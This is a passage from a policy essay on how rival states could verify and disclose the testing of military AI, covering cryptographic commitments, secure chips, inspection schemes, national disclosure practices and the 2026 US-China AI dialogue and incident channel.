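1. A puts the model's file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function gives a fingerprint of 64 characters. A sends it to B. B cannot reconstruct the model from it, and A cannot practically produce a different model with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because A can no longer switch models unnoticed.

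2. B, or a body that both sides trust, chooses the test images and the pass mark, adds a long random number and sends A the fingerprint. The random number stops A from guessing the contents and checking whether its guess is right.

3. Engineers from both sides read and approve a short program that will run the test and count the errors.

4. A computer loads the model, the test and the program into a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the computer's owner. The program checks both fingerprints before it starts.

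5. The chip releases only a pass or fail and the fingerprints, with a digital signature made from a secret key inside the chip. B uses the signature to confirm that the result came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose secure hardware of this kind for evaluations between states, and note that some Nvidia chips already offer a version of it. They expected minimal versions of these methods to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-funded government. If A extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign any result. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a proposal for checking AI deals between hostile states, also comes with a warning that many pieces still need extensive work.

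#### Leaks through a pass or fail

Even perfect hardware would not remove the trade-off if B could run unlimited tests. Suppose that one of 1,000 paint patterns would hide a tank from A's swarm, and B wants to know which. B can test the model on tanks painted in half of the patterns, with a fail if it misses any tank. B learns from the result which half contains the pattern. By halving the remaining patterns each time, B can find it in at most ten tests.

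The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of runs or let a third party write the tests. A test that both sides could read beforehand would be safer for A, but A could then train its model on the answers.

#### Chips that both sides could trust

B has little reason to trust a chip that A built, and A may not want to put its model into one that B built. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rivals might share a design. They imagine a small security processor attached to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They doubt that commercial security chips would be secure enough, since manufacturers rush to release them and design them to withstand less determined attackers. Even an openly published design might contain a subtle weakness. For example, people have long suspected the US National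 Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards.

One of their solutions is for each bloc to supply its own security processor. Every result passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor is then useless unless the other has it too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra processor might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, so each might build its own, with one placed inside the other.

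They also propose that inspectors examine about one device in 1,000 at random. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But A would need only one tampered chip to forge a test result, and the inspectors would miss it 999 times in 1,000.

A rule like the one for nuclear recording equipment would work better here. A supplies ten identical machines, and B picks one to run the test and takes the other nine apart. If A has tampered with one machine, there is only a one in ten chance that B picks it for the test. If A has tampered with more, B is certain to take at least one of them apart. This assumes that B's engineers can recognise tampering, which is far from certain. Aarne and Petrie describe physical protection as a less established science than cryptography.

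#### What the proof leaves out

The signed result shows only that a particular file met a set standard on particular data, not that the test was any good. If all the images come from forests, the model can pass without any cheating and still fail in the desert. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluating AI models so immature that many important properties may be impossible to verify, even with secure chips.

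The chip also can't establish where the data came from. A simulator could have generated the desert images, or someone could have filmed them on one calm morning. And because the model is only part of the weapon, a test on stored images can't show whether motors overheat, whether enemy jamming cuts radio links, or what 50 drones do when they all identify the same lorry.

B would also want to know whether the drones in service use the model that passed. For a model that runs in a data centre, such as one that recommends targets to a headquarters, the secure chip could compare fingerprints each time the model starts. Drones are harder to check because each would need its own secure chip, and B's inspectors would have to visit A's bases to query the chips. While there, the inspectors could count the drones and see how A protects them. A could also install other software once the inspectors had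 left. Any new version would have a new fingerprint, so A would have to repeat the test after every update or use software that B had no evidence about, and in a war A would not wait for the test.

Technical proof is most promising for large models in known data centres, and much less so for drone swarms. For swarms, armies could start now by publishing their procedures and allowing random visits to announced test flights, although these measures would in theory provide weaker proof.

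### Helping a rival to be careful

B could also try to make A's weapons safer without checking anything. The best-known precedent is the United States sharing permissive action links with the Soviet Union. The early links were simple locks, but later versions were deep inside the warhead, so explaining one to a rival could reveal how part of the weapon worked.

In a 2024 article on American decisions to share nuclear safety and security technology, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that complex technologies need closer cooperation to transfer. A country can pass on a simple device by describing it, but engineers sharing a complex one have to work alongside the people they are teaching, because much of what they know is not in any drawing.

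American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated in this way from 1994 to 2005. They agreed on security rules beforehand and shared methods rather than designs. The American laboratories began a similar exchange with Chinese laboratories in 1994, but it ended in 1999, the year a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation that depends on personal contact can end for political reasons. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, although their experts still meet.

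Some knowledge about testing AI is as easy to pass on as the early locks. B can advise A in a single page to test-fly the swarm in every climate and to let an independent office refuse approval. Teaching A's engineers how to build a simulator that finds rare failures, or how to tell when a model has only memorised its test, is much harder. They might have to work with B's engineers on real systems, and each side would then learn about the other's capability. If Ding is right, the help that would most improve a rival's testing is also the hardest to give without exposing the weapon.

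The comparison with locks has limits. Once a warhead has a lock, the job is largely done, but an army has to repeat testing for every version of its software. Better testing also improves the weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. On the other hand, test software costs almost nothing to copy, so B could publish a good testing tool, though A would have to examine it for hidden code before using it.

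Sharing the locks also gave the Americans no evidence that the Soviets used them, since the Americans could not open Soviet warheads to check. If B sent A a testing tool, B would have similar difficulty knowing whether A's engineers ever ran it.

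## What governments now disclose about military AI testing

Governments already publish some evidence of how they test military AI, but most of it consists of policies and procedures that a rival can't check. The United States also publishes some test results, and reveals far more than China does. But in 2025 the US defence secretary halved the office that reports those results, and in 2026 he told the armed forces to field AI faster.

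### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American document is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person approves each target.

The directive requires developers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon changes after its operational tests, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding.

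Rivals can learn from the directive what American officers are supposed to do, but not which weapons senior officials have reviewed, whether they have ever refused one, or how often the deputy defence secretary has waived the review because of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A December 2024 law requires the department to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but these reports go to congressional committees, not to other governments.

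The directive is a policy, not a law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it, although the department must then tell Congress within 30 days. Dropping the retesting rule from a new version would give a rival better evidence of falling standards than any speech could.

The department has also published some of its testing methods. In December 2024 it issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 a guidebook on testing them during development. Engineers in other countries can use both, so the department apparently thinks general advice on testing reveals little sensitive information.

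### The office that reports test results

In 1983 Congress created an operational testing office in the Pentagon, so that people outside a weapons programme would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. Its director sends Congress an annual report and publishes a version of it. According to the report for 2019, the F-35 fighter had 873 unresolved faults. Few other militaries publish anything comparable.

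The office leaves out details that an enemy could use, and in some years it has produced a restricted edition alongside the public one. Even a short public verdict is good evidence of careful testing, because it shows that someone independent ran the tests, counted the faults and reported them, which embarrassed the programme's managers.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the trials, so the cut may not reduce the number of tests. But the services want their own programmes to succeed, so Congress wanted an independent office to check them. With half the staff, the office will have to watch fewer trials or watch each one less closely, unless software can do some of the work.

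Rivals will also find the office's future reports harder to interpret. If it reports fewer faults in a drone swarm, the swarm may be better, or there may be fewer people looking for faults.

### The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules. It creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Under the strategy, the newest commercial AI models should reach the department's users within 30 days of public release.

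The 30-day target limits how long the department can spend checking a new model after release. That may be enough time for a model that drafts reports, particularly if staff watch for errors afterwards, but it is less reassuring for one that recommends targets. The board can't waive tests that Congress requires, and major weapons programmes must still complete operational tests before full production.

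A Chinese planner who reads both documents has to decide which is the better guide to American practice. Suppose the planner first thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the Americans test fully, and that a government that means to cut tests is three times as likely to publish such a strategy as one that means to test fully. The planner's estimate should then fall to 57 per cent. That is below the two thirds at which China should test fully itself in the earlier game, where each side wants to match the other. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a document meant to hurry American officials could also make a rival less careful.

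### Britain's rules and a published accident

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. Its rules cover AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons. The main defence organisations each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams have to assess the risks and justify how they check their models over the system's whole life. A rival can learn about British assurance practices from the document, but not how any weapon performed.

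Britain has been more open about one accident with an automated weapon. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer mistook the jet for an incoming missile. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence published an inquiry that blamed several factors, including the computer's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, the American crew's training and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review. The summary described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software.

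These reports describe a fault in detail that a military would normally hide. But the dead were allies, and the accident was impossible to conceal. A government would face much less pressure to explain why a drone attacked the wrong vehicle on a closed test range.

### What China publishes

China's official documents mostly state principles. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, its government called for weapons to remain under human control and for countries to improve the safety and reliability of their AI. It also warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable, including ones that nobody can stop after launch. An arms-control white paper of November 2025 makes a similar case for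 restraint. None of the three documents describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tests a particular system.

Chinese state media have reported that a regulation on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. Official summaries describe performance trials, operational trials and in-service assessment. A foreign reader can conclude that the PLA has a formal testing system, but can't tell how strictly the PLA applies it to AI.

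Chinese military journals are more revealing. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 articles that Chinese defence experts published between 2017 and 2022. Many of the experts doubted that the PLA could make AI trustworthy enough for war, and their concerns included inadequate testing and poor data.

These articles are some evidence against the assumption that China's military is indifferent to failures. They are weaker evidence of what the military does in practice, since researchers may exaggerate a problem to win funding, and editors may not print the most sensitive findings. The articles are also several years old, so the PLA may have since fixed problems they describe, such as inadequate tests.

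The next table sorts what the three governments release by the four kinds of information a rival might want.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Demonstrations, budgets, purchase plans | Some programmes and spending | Parades and arms exhibitions |
| Assurance practices | Directive 3000.09, test manuals, AI strategy | JSP 936 | Position papers, summaries of the testing regulation |
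| Test results | Annual report of the test office | Very little | Very little, apart from general complaints in journals |
| Accidents | Some investigations | Some inquiries | Very little |

American planners therefore have to allow for a wider range of Chinese practices than Chinese planners do for American ones. The Americans can infer little from China's silence about test results, because the PLA keeps most things secret. American openness may not reassure China either, because it has let China see the directive's careful rules but also the cuts to the test office and a strategy that treats testing as an obstacle.

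### What international texts ask states to reveal

In 2019, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. This is the broadest agreement that mentions testing. Under one principle, states should assess and reduce risks while they design, test and deploy such weapons. The principles are not binding, and no state has to report what its assessments found.

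The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will rigorously test military AI for its intended uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that it has not lost critical safety features. They also promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures.

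According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. Horowitz, who worked on it as a Pentagon official, claims only that it has started to create shared norms. Each government decides what information is appropriate to disclose, so it could keep its promise by publishing a policy but no test results. Still, the promise is the closest any of these texts comes to asking the United States for regular disclosure about testing.

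A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced three more texts. The United States and China both supported the first, at The Hague in 2023. The United States supported the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, but neither the United States nor China did. It stressed robust testing and encouraged states to share information about national oversight where their security allowed.

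The American government changed in January 2025, and the new one was less interested in international rules on AI in general. We therefore can't conclude that the two countries withdrew because requests for disclosure had begun to appear in the texts.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which invites governments to describe their policies but does not require them to disclose anything about their tests. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, again said that weapons should stay under human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

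### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Horowitz notes that the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The statement covers who decides but gives no information about the systems that advise them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz warns that a future officer with too much confidence in an AI system might be less likely to suspect an error. Human control is therefore more useful if the people in charge know how often the system fails, which they can learn only from tests. These tests are limited because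 engineers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks and must rely on simulated ones.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency".

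Trump and Xi endorsed an AI dialogue and an incident channel later that week. The two governments' accounts are nearly identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and says the next exchange was due "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it AI and says the exchange would occur "in November 2026". Both describe the dialogue as talks on risks and benefits, without mentioning testing or military systems.

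The Chinese document separately says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But the first session of the AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials are unlikely to know much about either military's test records and have little authority to release them.

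Testing first appeared in the public plans on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the only official statement about the talks that includes any promise on testing, and it describes an American expectation about advanced models in general, not weapons. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not include it.

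Such an exchange could still have some military value. The Pentagon wants its staff to use the newest commercial models, so better tests before release would catch some faults before they reached a headquarters. China would not learn from the exchange whether the Americans had retested a model for military work.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. When he later described the summit, he mentioned an agreement between the two leaders but no session of the dialogue.

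#### What a notice could tell a rival

The governments have not said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report, or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a notice is useful only if the other side can interpret it.

Suppose state A deliberately sends a drone across state B's border on one patrol in 4,000. If A tests its drones poorly and they also stray across by accident on one patrol in 100, only about 2 per cent of crossings are deliberate. If A tests them well and they stray on one patrol in 1,000, there are far fewer crossings, but 20 per cent are deliberate. Better testing therefore reduces the number of incidents but gives B more reason to suspect each one, so states that test well still need a way to explain accidents.

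A reliable channel is more useful, but it also makes a missed message more alarming. In this example, B starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a crossing was deliberate. If the careful version of A sends a notice within an hour after 90 per cent of accidents, and a false notice as cover after 60 per cent of deliberate crossings, a notice lowers B's estimate to 14 per cent and silence raises it to 50. If A's officials are slow, and send a prompt notice after only 30 per cent of accidents and 20 per cent of deliberate crossings, a notice still lowers the estimate to 14 per cent, but silence raises it only to 22.

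The record of earlier channels suggests the slow version is more realistic. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

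Companies may cause another delay. A developer may discover that its AI has done something dangerous before its government does, and the government can't report the incident until it finds out. Lim and Kok describe the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan.

### The Shenzhen statement

On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, quotes no Chinese official confirming the agreement.

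Bessent described the agreement in two ways. The broader version covers "any military decisions", while the narrower one is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual attacks to a drone swarm. The broader version would require human involvement in each attack, though Bessent did not say whether approving a list of targets beforehand would be enough.

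The agreement also gives neither country any information about the other's tests. Suppose two armies both keep a human involved by having an officer approve a targeting system's suggestions, and each officer catches half the errors. If one army's system is wrong one time in ten, one attack in 20 will be a mistake, compared with one in 200 for an army whose well-tested system is wrong one time in 100.

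Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, either, because a drone under remote control looks the same as one that chooses its own target. The 2024 nuclear statement is also hard to verify, but a nuclear launch is a single, momentous decision that leaders already want to make themselves. They have much less reason to keep approving small attacks in a fast-moving battle.

The next table lists what each agreement asks states to do about testing and disclosure.

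| Agreement | Who accepts it | Testing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | United States and China | Assess risks during testing | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States, not China | Test rigorously throughout a system's life | "Appropriate" information |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | Neither | Test robustly | Oversight arrangements, where security allows |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | United States and China | Nothing | None |
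| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | Nothing in either official account | Undefined incidents |
| Shenzhen statement, 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | Nothing | None |

None of these texts discloses how any country tested a weapon. China supports only the ones that contain no request for information about testing or oversight.

### Why Beijing might hold back

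Some Americans support the US-China AI talks because of what they could reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue lets the United States see where China is going with AI, and its "successes and failures". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Other former officials agreed that the talks would serve American security.

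Chu was arguing to Americans who might see talking to China as a concession. But Chinese officials can read the argument too, and it gives them a good reason to say less. If a Chinese delegate explains that a model fails when sensors are jammed, the Americans may help prevent an accident, or they may tell their own forces to jam the sensors. A delegate who can't tell which will happen is safer describing only successes.

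The risk for China is economic as well as military. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. If Chinese engineers admitted they lacked the computing power to simulate enough battles, American officials could take this as proof that the restrictions were working and tighten them. In September, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, which China denied. China argues that concern about AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

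The trade-off between transparency and security is weaker for some subjects than for others. Chinese officials could describe who approves a system, or what happens after a failed test, without disclosing any faults. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has said that cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes. American officials have the same reason to be cautious about disclosing faults, but they have already published many of their procedures and would lose little by explaining them, whereas China would be giving up secrecy it still has.

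### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for military AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

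Sisson argued that only humans should be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether an AI had malfunctioned or followed orders. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide alone to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and also called for protecting energy, finance and healthcare.

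As AsiaOne describes them, these proposals cover how states use AI, not how they test it, but they would make some claims about testing easier to understand. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two countries could use the phrase for very different amounts of autonomy. With a shared definition, if one country said it had tested whether an operator can stop a weapon in time, the other would know what the claim meant.

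Jiang also called for a military hotline for AI incidents, which would let one side tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because officials could send that message before they knew what had happened. This might reduce the delays that Freeman describes, if China's leaders authorised such messages in advance.

Lonergan, writing in November, treats the official dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They include no verification or enforcement and would neither slow innovation nor change the balance of AI power, but Lonergan thinks they could reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making communication easier. This seems a fair assessment of what the two governments have announced, though communication through the channel depends on rules that the governments have not made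 public.

An agreement between armed forces would be a more natural place to discuss testing than a dialogue within trade talks. Horowitz suggests that an incidents agreement like the one in the 2021 CNAS report could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. If a drone strayed, naval officers could ask how the other side had tested the drone's navigation and whether it would repeat the tests before the next patrol.
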